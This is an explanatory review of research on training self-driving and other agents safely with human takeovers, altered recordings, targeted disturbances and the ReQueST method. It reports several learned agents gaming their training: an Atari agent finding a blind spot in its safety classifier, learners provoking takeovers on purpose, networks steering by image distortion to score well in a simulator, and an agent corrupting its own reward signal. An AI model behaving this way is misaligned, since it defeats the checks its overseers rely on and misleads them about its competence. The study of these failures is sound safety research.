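A program could decide when the expert should take over faster than a person could. Zhang and Cho (2016) had already proposed such a program, SafeDAgger, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A second neural network, the safety policy, predicts from the camera image whether the driving policy's steering will differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert drives, and only those moments go into the training data. Zhang and Cho set the limit on this difference so that roughly a fifth of the original training examples counted as unsafe.

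They tested this in a racing simulator with other cars on the track. The expert was a program that had the positions of all the other cars. With the switch, even the purely cloned policy completed its test laps without trouble, handing control to the expert 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy could drive the laps perfectly on its own, and it improved much faster than it did under DAgger.

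The switch would be less useful in front of a stopped car, because Zhang and Cho compared only steering, not braking. If both the expert and the policy would steer straight but only the expert would brake, their steering angles match and the moment is labeled "safe" for training. The expert also took over instantly, which a person cannot do. In one extra run, the safety policy predicted trouble a second ahead, with similar results, but the driver in the example needed 1.5 seconds.

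In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. A human watched the agent play an Atari video game. Whenever an action would lead directly to a catastrophe, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over from the human.

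Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero. An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier failed to detect the danger. Dying there let the agent replay part of the level for more points.

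Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and they note that only some road accidents can be prevented that late. They also slowed the games down for the human supervisor and rule out the method for real tasks that are inherently fast.

Their estimate of the human's working time raises another difficulty. It is the product of three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N.

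Here t is the time the human takes per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the classifier, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that good from the start, the human would have had to watch for 110 days. Safety drivers face the same problem, since the better the policy drives, the longer they must watch to collect each new example of danger.

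### Using the takeover itself as a signal

HG-DAgger learns from what the human does after a takeover, but it doesn't use the takeover itself as evidence that the policy was doing something wrong. Three later methods, from an overlapping group of researchers, use both kinds of information.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the first, EGPO, in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. The supervisor is usually a trained driving policy, which takes over when it assigns the learner's action too low a probability. The learner receives the ordinary reward for making progress, along with a penalty that rises if takeovers exceed a set limit. In simulated traffic, EGPO kept crashes during training close to zero. On new roads, the learner reached its destination on 85% of drives, about as often as its supervisor. But the supervisor first had to learn by trial and error in the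 simulator.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the supervising policy with a person and removed the reward. Their method, HACO, learns a score for each possible action in each situation. During a takeover, training raises the score of the human's action and lowers the score of the action the policy would have taken. HACO also applies a penalty at the first moment of each takeover, which grows with the difference between the policy's action and the human's.

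Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP, is simpler. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the target score at +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action it replaced. Most recorded moments involve no takeover and have no such label. For these, the program uses the rule

Q(s, a) = γ · max Q(s′, a′),

in which Q(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in the next situation scores 1, the current action scores 0.9, and a good one a step earlier scores 0.81. What the human shows in a few seconds of takeover thus affects the scores of the actions that led up to it. HG-DAgger discards those moments.

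Takeovers are difficult to use as a training signal because a policy can score well by provoking them. Without a penalty for takeovers, both the EGPO and HACO learners drove straight for the edge of the road, where the supervisor always rescued them. When tested without the supervisor, they completed no drives. Penalising every takeover equally also failed in HACO, where the trained car stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because humans react late. By the time the person takes over, the policy may already be correcting itself, so the penalty falls on a correct action.

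The table below compares the methods when a person supervised them in the MetaDrive driving simulator. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no supervisor.

| Method and experiment | Steps driven by the human, of all training steps | Crashes in training | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, small trial on a single map | part of 15,000 | 6 | 90% |
| HACO, in its own study | 8,300 of 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
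| HACO, in the PVP study | 19,200 of 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger, in the PVP study | 39,000 of 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| PVP | 14,600 of 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| SAC | 0 of 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |

Training with a human supervisor led to far fewer crashes than unsupervised trial and error, but it did not guarantee that the policy learned to drive. HG-DAgger had fewer training crashes than PVP, yet failed nearly every test. Li and colleagues found much the same, and attribute it to HG-DAgger giving no extra weight to the few takeovers that matter most. The roads also had moving traffic and scattered obstacles, which made them much harder than Kelly and colleagues' row of parked cars.

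The two results for HACO are a reason for caution about all of these figures. It succeeded on 83% of test drives in one study, where the supervisor had a steering wheel and pedals, and on 14% in the other, where the supervisor had a keyboard. Most of the comparisons with other takeover methods also rest on one or a few runs, since each run takes a person's time.

The crash counts do not apply to real roads either. HACO crashed 30 times in about 50 minutes of training, which would be intolerable in a real car. But a person driving alone with the keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, so many of HACO's crashes were probably due to the crowded simulated roads and the controls rather than the learner.

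The supervisor's habits also affect the policy. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and HACO's policies learned to drive slowly and give way too often. Frequent, short takeovers worked better than rare, long ones, which cut HACO's success rate to 40%, but they are more work for the supervisor. Peng and colleagues removed the random variation from PVP's actions because the jitter exhausted people, and those who tried the different methods rated PVP the least stressful. But PVP still relies on the supervisor paying attention throughout, which is hard for a safety driver on a long shift.

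Of the methods described so far in this section, only HG-DAgger put a learning policy in a real car. SafeDAgger, the blocking method, EGPO, HACO and PVP all ran only in simulators or video games. Li and colleagues cite the risk to human subjects as one reason.

### Takeovers from real roads, 2025 and 2026

More recently, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trained a policy from scratch on a real vehicle. The policy drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, and the human took over often. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the training route without help. It then drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle. This shows that the approach can work outside a simulator, but the human had to be present for the most dangerous part of the learning.

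The alternative is to learn from takeovers that happen anyway when people test or use cars that already drive fairly well. In *DRARL* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues drew on 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They recreated two kinds in the CARLA simulator: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and an overtaking car cutting in sharply.

Their method looks for the cause of each takeover in the seconds before it. A prediction model trained on the policy's past experience estimates where each nearby road user will be a second later. The cause begins when one of them does something the model gave less than a 0.01% chance, such as a pedestrian speeding up instead of giving way. If nobody does, the program classes the takeover as casual and ignores it. Otherwise, the policy practises on simulated variations of the event.

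Practice that began at the moment of takeover gave almost no improvement, because the mistake usually came earlier. When the prediction model selected the starting point, the policy passed 82% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases and 81% of the cut-ins. A policy that practised on plain replays of the recordings passed 55% and 58%. The training used fewer than 5% of the cases, but all the tests were in simulation.

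*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection, 11,162 takeovers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after. Most of the takeovers had little to do with imminent crashes. Navigation accounted for 36%, lane changes for 34%, and avoiding an obstacle for 22%.

Drivers sometimes intervened when the car's plan was fine, and sometimes too late. A policy that copies late corrections learns to react late. Ren and colleagues therefore made copies of each correction that began 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds earlier, so the policy can learn to act early even when the driver acts late. In the example of the car at 20 m/s, starting to brake 1.5 seconds earlier moves the takeover from 30 m to 60 m.

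A manoeuvre shifted in time may not suit the car's location at that moment, and some of the shifted paths left the road. A second network therefore scored the shifted corrections alongside variations of the car's own plans. The program replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when another path scored clearly better. It made a replacement at about a third of the moments in that window.

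Ren and colleagues tested the resulting policy in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The original policy got through 70.9% of them without a collision or other failure. Direct copying of the drivers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method to 81.6%. Timing seems to matter a good deal. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. The tests were closed-loop for the car, but the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths and could not respond to the car.

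Learning from existing recordings adds no new danger, although drivers and the people around them were at risk when the takeovers happened. The recordings also include only the dangers that a driver noticed and acted on. If the car nearly hit a cyclist under the policy's control while the driver was looking elsewhere, there was no takeover to record.

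## Altering recorded drives: NVIDIA's PilotNet and Waymo's ChauffeurNet

Recordings of takeovers are scarce, and each one comes from a moment when a real car was already going wrong. Ordinary driving is plentiful and mostly safe, so two companies made recovery data by altering recordings of it on a computer. The chip maker NVIDIA, starting in 2015, altered the camera images, as Pomerleau had. The self-driving company Waymo, in work published in 2018, altered the car's path.

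### Shifted views and a two-second correction

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of the NVIDIA system later named PilotNet. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a person drove normally. The left and right cameras show what the centre camera would see if the car were further to one side. For other shifts, and for rotations, software transforms the nearest camera's image. Like Pomerleau's software, it assumes flat ground, so cars, poles and trees look distorted.

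The program draws the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the spread the team measured in human driving. The team later put the typical human spread at about 20 cm, which would make 95% of the shifts smaller than 80 cm. The steering label is the command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction in two seconds, or 40 m at 20 m/s.

Rotations turned out to be essential. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team first tested the idea on a small wheeled robot. When they trained its network only on shifted views, the robot drifted off a cycle path after a few tens of metres. It stayed on the path once they added rotated views.

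Later versions of PilotNet output a path of 100 points spaced a metre apart instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller steers the car along it. A path carries over better from one car to another because the same steering angle takes different cars along different curves.

The team's main measure was the mean distance between failures, the distance driven divided by the number of failures. On the road, a failure is a takeover the human had to make to avoid a dangerous situation. For quicker comparisons, the team built a simulator that replays real video. As the policy steers, the simulator works out where the car would be and transforms the nearest recorded frame to show the road from there. In the simulator, the policy fails if a wheel touches a lane boundary.

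Early versions averaged about 10 km on a New Jersey highway. By mid-2020, the average on highways was about 500 km, with a single camera and no maps, radar or laser rangefinder. That average excludes stretches where highways split or merge, and it measures only steering.

### Better scores, worse driving

In 2016, the team judged that the distortions did not matter much for training. In mid-2019, as the team added training data and adjusted the network, the real car began to grow less stable even though the distance between failures in the simulator kept rising.

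The first clue came from recordings of human drivers changing lanes that had got into the simulator tests by mistake. The networks had been trained only to stay in their lane, yet they changed lanes perfectly along with the recordings.

Bojarski and colleagues eventually worked out why. An untransformed frame has no distortion, but the further the simulated car strays from the recorded path, the more the poles and cars in the frame lean. During training, the right answer for every distorted view had been to return to the human's path, where the distortion disappears, so the networks learned to steer to reduce the distortion. This kept the car on a competent driver's path and earned an excellent score in the simulator, which used the same transformation, but camera images from a real road don't have this distortion to steer by.

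Pomerleau had met the same kind of fault in his smeared edge lines, but it was noticeable because his network drove badly. At NVIDIA, the flaw was in both the training and the simulator used for testing, so the engineers were selecting for it when they kept the networks that scored best. Even a closed-loop test can mislead if its images are made the same way as the training images.

To measure the effect, the team drove a stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should take the same line in both replays, while one that follows the distortion should lean the way the human did. Let y_L and y_R be the network's average offsets from the lane centre in the two replays, ȳ the mean of the two, and h_L and h_R the human's offsets, with left counted as positive. The score is

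½ · | (y_L − ȳ) / h_L + (y_R − ȳ) / h_R | × 100%.

Suppose the human drove 40 cm left of centre and then 40 cm right of it, and the network drove 30 cm left and then 10 cm right. The network's mean position is 10 cm left of centre. It deviates from that mean by 20 cm each way, half as much as the human, so it scores 50%. The constant 10 cm offset does not affect the score because it is a different fault.

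Networks trained to follow the human's path often scored above 50%. The team fixed this by having people mark the lane edges in the recordings, then training the networks to follow the line halfway between them. Suppose the driver was 20 cm left of centre. The original frame is undistorted but labelled "steer right", while a copy shifted 20 cm to the right is distorted but labelled "go straight". Because drivers wander at random, the distortion no longer predicts the label. Networks trained this way scored under 5% and drove very well on the road.

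More accurate geometry reduces the distortion but doesn't remove the problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai estimated the distance to each point in the image instead of assuming flat ground. They report that policies still exploit the remaining flaws. To counter this, they added noise during training so that only about 700 bits of information could pass from the image-processing network to the one that steers. They also built a *learned simulator*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what would follow from an action. It generates new frames instead of distorting old ones.

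They tested the policies in a third, hand-built simulator. When started slightly out of position, a cloned policy settled into its lane in 5 of 24 tests. Policies trained on altered views or in the learned simulator passed all 24, although the cloned policy had matched human paths most closely on recorded drives. Both simulator-trained policies then steered the cars of 500 users over about two months. The published figures give the share of time users kept the system switched on, which is weak evidence of how safely it drove.

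### Bending the path in a drawing

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) avoids distorted images by giving the policy simple drawings of the scene from above instead of camera images. A separate perception system produces the drawings from the car's sensors. They cover 80 m by 80 m, with 64 m ahead of the car, and show the lanes, kerbs, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limit, intended route and the car's positions over the past eight seconds, with other road users as boxes. The policy outputs a path for the next two seconds.

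The computer can show the view from a different position simply by redrawing the scene from there, without distorting it. To make a recovery example, a program takes a stretch of recorded path and keeps its start and end fixed. It moves the midpoint, which stands for the car's current position, by up to half a metre along the road and up to half a metre across it, and turns the car by up to 60° either way. Then it fits a smooth curve through the three points. The policy is given the first half of the curve, where the car strays, as the car's past motion, and learns to produce the second half, where the car rejoins the path the human took. The program discards curves too sharp to be practical and gives the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples, so that the policy doesn't learn to weave.

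Some of the bent paths clip a parked car or mount the kerb. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose, because the recordings contained no collisions for the policy to learn from. But a policy should not copy a path that runs through a parked car, so they added penalties that apply whatever the human did. The collision penalty is

L = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y),

where the sum runs over all W × H pixels of the drawing. B is the probability, according to the policy, that its own car will cover that pixel at a given moment, and O is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applies to any part of the car that leaves the road. With unaltered recordings, the collision penalty would soon stop having any effect, since a policy that has learned to stay close to the human's path rarely hits anything.

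When a bent path runs into a parked car, imitation rewards a collision that the penalty punishes. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off the imitation loss at random for half of the training examples, which they call imitation dropout. They also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples, because a policy that sees them can learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, much like the braking car that Spencer and colleagues describe.

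### What each component added

The training data contained about 26 million examples (30 million in the paper's abstract), or some 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers left out highways because the policy could see only 64 m ahead, which is about the distance a car moving at 30 m/s needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s².

They compared five versions of the policy in closed-loop simulation. All five could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. The harder tests had 20 variations each, with different starting speeds:

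| Training | Passing a parked car | Starting out of position before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck behind it | Never recovers |
| Imitation and bent paths | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at the lower speeds, half of the runs |
| Imitation, bent paths and penalties | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at the lower speeds, half of the runs |
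| As above, with imitation at half weight | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
| As above, with imitation dropout instead | Hits it 10% of the time | Always recovers |

Trained on sixty days of expert driving alone, the policy recovered from none of the 20 displaced starts. Adding bent paths to the training data let it recover from half of them, but made little difference to how often it hit the parked car. Those collisions fell only when training sometimes dropped the imitation loss and used the penalties alone. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the fastest runs left too little time to steer around the parked car.

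Results were less clear in a third test, with a slower car ahead. Some versions braked to a stop and stayed there, and most of them hit the car when the difference in speed was greatest. The version with imitation dropout tried to pass in two runs and grazed the edge of the road. The version with imitation at half weight therefore did better in this test.

As at comma.ai, accuracy on recorded drives predicted driving ability poorly. The policy trained by imitation alone stayed closer to the human's path than the full version did, but it drove far worse in the closed-loop tests. The full version also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs, but the evidence is a set of videos, with no failure rate. Bansal and colleagues considered it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

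A bent path changes only the car's own movements. Other road users still move as they did in the recording, so a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement never steps out, and no other driver brakes because the car has swerved. No human drove the second half of the curve either, and it always returns smoothly, even where a person might have braked hard or waited.

### Disturbing the driver instead

Another option is to disturb the vehicle while a person drives and train on the person's corrections, as the 2017 study of conditional imitation learning did. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands.

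They match the noise to the policy's errors. They train a policy on a first batch of demonstrations and compare its commands with the human's. If its steering is typically off by 2°, say, they add about that much noise to the steering in the next batch, or more if they expect the policy to do worse on its own. The human then has to correct roughly the mistakes the policy would make, without the policy ever being in control.

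Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. The robot succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% after ordinary demonstrations. With more noise, it succeeded 72% of the time. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the noise had become too strong for the people to counteract.

Random noise seldom leads to the most dangerous places, so Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, aim the disturbance at them. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from failure, with zero or less meaning that the vehicle has already failed, for example by hitting an obstacle. Before any driving takes place, a program computes for every state

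V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest l reached from x onwards.

V measures how close the vehicle will come to failure if the driver acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. If V is zero or less, the driver cannot be sure of avoiding failure. During the demonstration, the program adds the disturbance that lowers V the most, at a random strength up to a set limit.

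Ciftci and colleagues first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot among obstacles, with a program as the demonstrator. The trained policy collided in 19% of runs when the disturbance was limited to a fifth of the robot's maximum turning rate, 11% at two fifths and 7% at three fifths. However, the policies trained under stronger disturbances did the task less efficiently. Random noise, including DART's, did not make the policy safer in this test, so the direction of the disturbance seems to matter a good deal.

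A human then demonstrated by flying a small drone between cylinders. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of 20 test flights over four arrangements of cylinders. With SAFE-GIL demonstrations, it never crashed, even in the two arrangements that were new to it. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 flights.

Unlike an altered recording, this method captures real reactions. The human decides when to brake and how sharply to turn, and the vehicle actually responds, including by sliding. In traffic, other drivers would react too. But to get these reactions, the method has to push a person towards danger. Ciftci and colleagues warn that the demonstrator may fail to recover if the disturbance is too strong, and suggest adding a safety program that steps in as a last resort.

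Neither study used a car, and the pilot risked only a small drone. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side. At 20 m/s, a disturbance that turns the car by 2° moves it 70 cm sideways in one second. Random noise would push it towards the verge about as often as towards oncoming traffic. SAFE-GIL's disturbance would push it towards oncoming traffic whenever that was the greater danger, putting people in other cars at risk without their agreement.

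### From altered recordings to trial and error

Bansal and colleagues expected that rare and highly interactive situations would require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Four years later, another group at Waymo tried it. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy drove in simulations of these segments, and the training program maximised

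expected total reward + λ · (average log-probability that the policy gives to the human's actions),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The reward is a penalty that begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and grows as it gets closer. In familiar situations, the policy learns from both terms. In places where no human drove, it learns mainly from the reward, so nobody has to demonstrate the recovery or draw it.

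A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing Waymo planning program was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table gives the share of segments in which each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest tenth. In closed-loop imitation, the policy also drives in the simulator, but training only teaches it to drive like a human.

| Method | Hardest 1% of segments | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
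|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy drove 12% less distance than the human, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. In another experiment, a small extra reward for progress recovered much of that distance without a major increase in failures.

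As in Ren and colleagues' tests, the simulated traffic could not react, which probably worsened the combined policy's results. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each of the two leading methods by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, another vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. On a real road, some of those other drivers would have braked.

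NVIDIA has since moved in the same direction. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run inside a car. It plans a path using cameras all around the vehicle and, when needed, writes out its reasoning first. The last stage of its training is reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator, which improved its driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without that stage.

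The recordings have also grown. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the series, was trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, compared with about 72 hours for the first PilotNet. Yet KE:SAI's own model, with 68 million parameters and less than a day of training on eight processors, scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, 1.5, in the AlpaSim simulator. Its training includes measures against the copycat problem, in which a model extrapolates from past motion. Bansal and colleagues had countered the same problem by hiding the car's earlier positions.

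## Humans explore only safe places and the agent imagines the rest: ReQueST, 2019 and 2022

Reinforcement learning of the kind Waymo and NVIDIA used needs a simulator and a reward that engineers can write as a formula, such as a penalty for coming within a metre of another car. Without either, an agent that learns by trial and error can find out what is dangerous only by doing it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to drive a car off a cliff before it can learn not to. Researchers call this the *safe exploration problem*.

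*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes the hardest version of this problem, in which the agent starts out knowing neither how its surroundings work nor which states are unsafe. A person can tell the agent which states are unsafe, but in earlier methods people judged what the agent had already done, so it had to do something dangerous before people could judge it to be dangerous.

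People often learn about danger by imagining it, as Rahtz and his co-authors point out in a blog post, *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. ReQueST (Reward Query Synthesis via Trajectory Optimisation) is meant to give an agent the same ability. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). The 2022 study, also from DeepMind, was the first to try it with real people.

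### From safe recordings to a planner

In its 2022 form, ReQueST works as follows:

1. People explore the real environment while avoiding anything dangerous. A computer records what they see and do.
2. A training program fits a learned simulator to the recordings.
3. The simulator generates hypothetical trajectories, which are short clips of things the agent might do, including dangerous ones.
4. A person watches the clips and rates them.
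5. The program fits a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how the person would rate any view. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
6. The agent enters the real environment with a planner. The planner tries out many series of actions in the simulator, scores each with the reward model, carries out the first part of the best one, and plans again.

The agent does not copy the explorers, so they don't have to drive well or even attempt the task. Their recordings only need to show what different actions lead to. The person reviewing a clip can take as long as they like, whereas the human who blocked dangerous actions in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments had to react in time.

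### Choosing which dangers to show

Most random clips show nothing of interest, and a person's time is expensive. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the program search for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability that the trajectory would occur, according to the simulator, and J measures how useful a rating of it would be. They use four versions of J and generate clips with each in turn. In Car Racing, a simple video game in which the camera looks down on a car and a track, the four produce quite different clips:

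| What the search looks for | Purpose | What the car does in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward networks | To get ratings where the model is unsure | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | To catch bad behaviour that the model rates highly | Follows the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of danger | Leaves the road as quickly as possible |
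| Difference from clips already rated | To cover more kinds of behaviour | Stays still |

The number λ controls how realistic the clips must be. When λ is zero, the search can produce impossible sequences, which may be informative but hard for a person to judge. In Car Racing, the best results came from allowing only sequences that the simulator could generate.

A human explorer should never search for low predicted reward in a real car. The agent can do this safely in a simulator, but it finds only what the reward model already rates as bad. The other searches can find dangers that the model does not yet rate as bad, as long as the simulator can generate them.

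The 2019 version asks the user to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model estimates the probability of each label and multiplies it by a fixed value. In Car Racing, where "good" means reaching a new piece of road and "unsafe" means leaving the road, the predicted reward is

R = 10 · p(good) − 1 · p(unsafe).

The planner will therefore accept a 90% chance of leaving the road for a 10% chance of reaching a new piece of it, since 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1. Reddy and colleagues chose these values so that the car would not be too cautious. In their other driving-like task, map navigation, they set the values at 1 for reaching the goal and −10 for entering a trap, so a 10% chance of the trap outweighs a 90% chance of the goal. Because an engineer sets these values, the person who rates the clips decides what counts as dangerous but not how much danger is acceptable.

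### Simulated users, 2019

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled every moment correctly. The navigation map had a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started at the lower left in training, but in the test it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap.

Two comparison methods collected labels only on what the agent did from its training position. Their agents rarely came near the trap during training, never learned about it, and ended up in it in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of tests, according to Leike and Reddy.

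The search for high predicted reward also exposed an early error in the reward model. The first examples of good positions lay above and to the right of the start, so the model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The search produced points in the far corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral, and these labels corrected the model before the agent acted on the error.

But the navigation task did not test the learned simulator. The researchers wrote the rule of motion by hand, and the program could generate questions about any point on the map, including points the agent could not reach in one step. When the agent started from the same place in the test as in training, the comparison methods did at least as well as ReQueST.

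Car Racing did use a learned simulator. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt the result more than leaving out any other search, because trips off the road were rare in the training data unless the program looked for them. In navigation, leaving out this search made no difference.

To keep the experiment simple, Reddy and colleagues trained this simulator on data from a car driving at random. The method therefore avoided danger only while learning what the user wanted, and the car could still crash while thesimulator was learning how it moves. They argue that one simulator can serve many later tasks, so the early accidents need not be repeated for each, and that recordings of safe expert driving could replace the random ones. Only expert recordings would be acceptable on a real road, and the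 2019 experiments did not try them.

### Apples, cliffs and 20 contractors, 2022

Rahtz and colleagues used a platform with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a switch. The agent saw the scene from its own point of view in a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels. It could turn and move forwards or backwards, and it scored by walking up to an apple, which then disappeared. An episode lasted up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. The "real" environment was also a simulation, built in Unity, the video-game engine that Beck and colleagues used, so a fall could not hurt anyone.

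In the cliff-edge version, the platform had no walls and a fall ended the episode. In the dangerous-blocks version, the platform had walls and two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the reward that a standard reinforcement learning agent received, so an agent that touched a block could corrupt its own reward signal. Each version came in three sizes, and the smallest was the hardest because the edge or the blocks were closest to the apples.

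Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, 160 hours in all, and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. Their instructions were to visit every part of the platform, look at things from many angles, sometimes eat apples and sometimes leave them, and above all not to fall off or touch the blocks. The software randomly varied the strength of each key press so that the simulator would learn the effects of large and small movements.

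The rating took only ten hours. A contractor drew a curve beneath each 50-frame clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing among three labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block. After 500 random clips, the program generated another 200, half by searching for high predicted reward and half for low. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the searches for disagreement and novelty.

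In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. After training, the ReQueST agent rarely fell and ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, and an agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

In the dangerous-blocks arenas, the standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward permanently high, and it collected hardly any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though its agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were in the way.

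All of ReQueST's training violations were the contractors' own mistakes. If the standard agent fell over 900 times and the largest reduction was twentyfold, the contractors must have fallen at least about 45 times in every cliff-edge arena. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls, and that incentives for care could bring the number close to zero. In real cars, 45 crashes would be far too many, although a driver who can be hurt has more reason to be careful than someone at a keyboard.

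These mistakes also put some falls in the first simulators' training data. To test whether that mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained a violation, trained new simulators on the rest, had contractors rate new clips and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. This is the study's most useful result for protecting human explorers, because it shows that an agent can learn to avoid an edge without any examples of anyone falling over it.

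### The contractors' work

The contractors gave informed consent and received a fixed hourly wage. During one round of feedback, they reported mild motion sickness caused by delays in the interface. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and in their ethics statement they recommend good pay, as many breaks as people want, and many contractors instead of long sessions for a few.

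Monotony affected the data too. Some contractors stood idle for much of a recording or walked in a straight line, so the researchers had to watch videos at high speed and count how often each person changed direction. In a real car, a bored explorer may hit something as well as waste a recording.

### Driving off the road inside the simulator

ReQueST's searches take a long time. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran ReQueST on Car Racing with human labels in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), and their computer needed over three minutes to produce each 50-step clip. For the run with the best combination of score and safety, a person would have had to wait about four hours, on top of an hour and 40 minutes of labelling.

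In their own method, DROPJ, a person does the searching by driving inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys for about five minutes and going off the road on purpose. A user then compares 500 pairs of clips from these drives, which took just over an hour, saying whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. Choices that depend on safety count for more in training.

The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent less time on the grass than one trained without the safety question, though it also covered less of the track. Its training included no driving on the real grass, while a standard reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps there.

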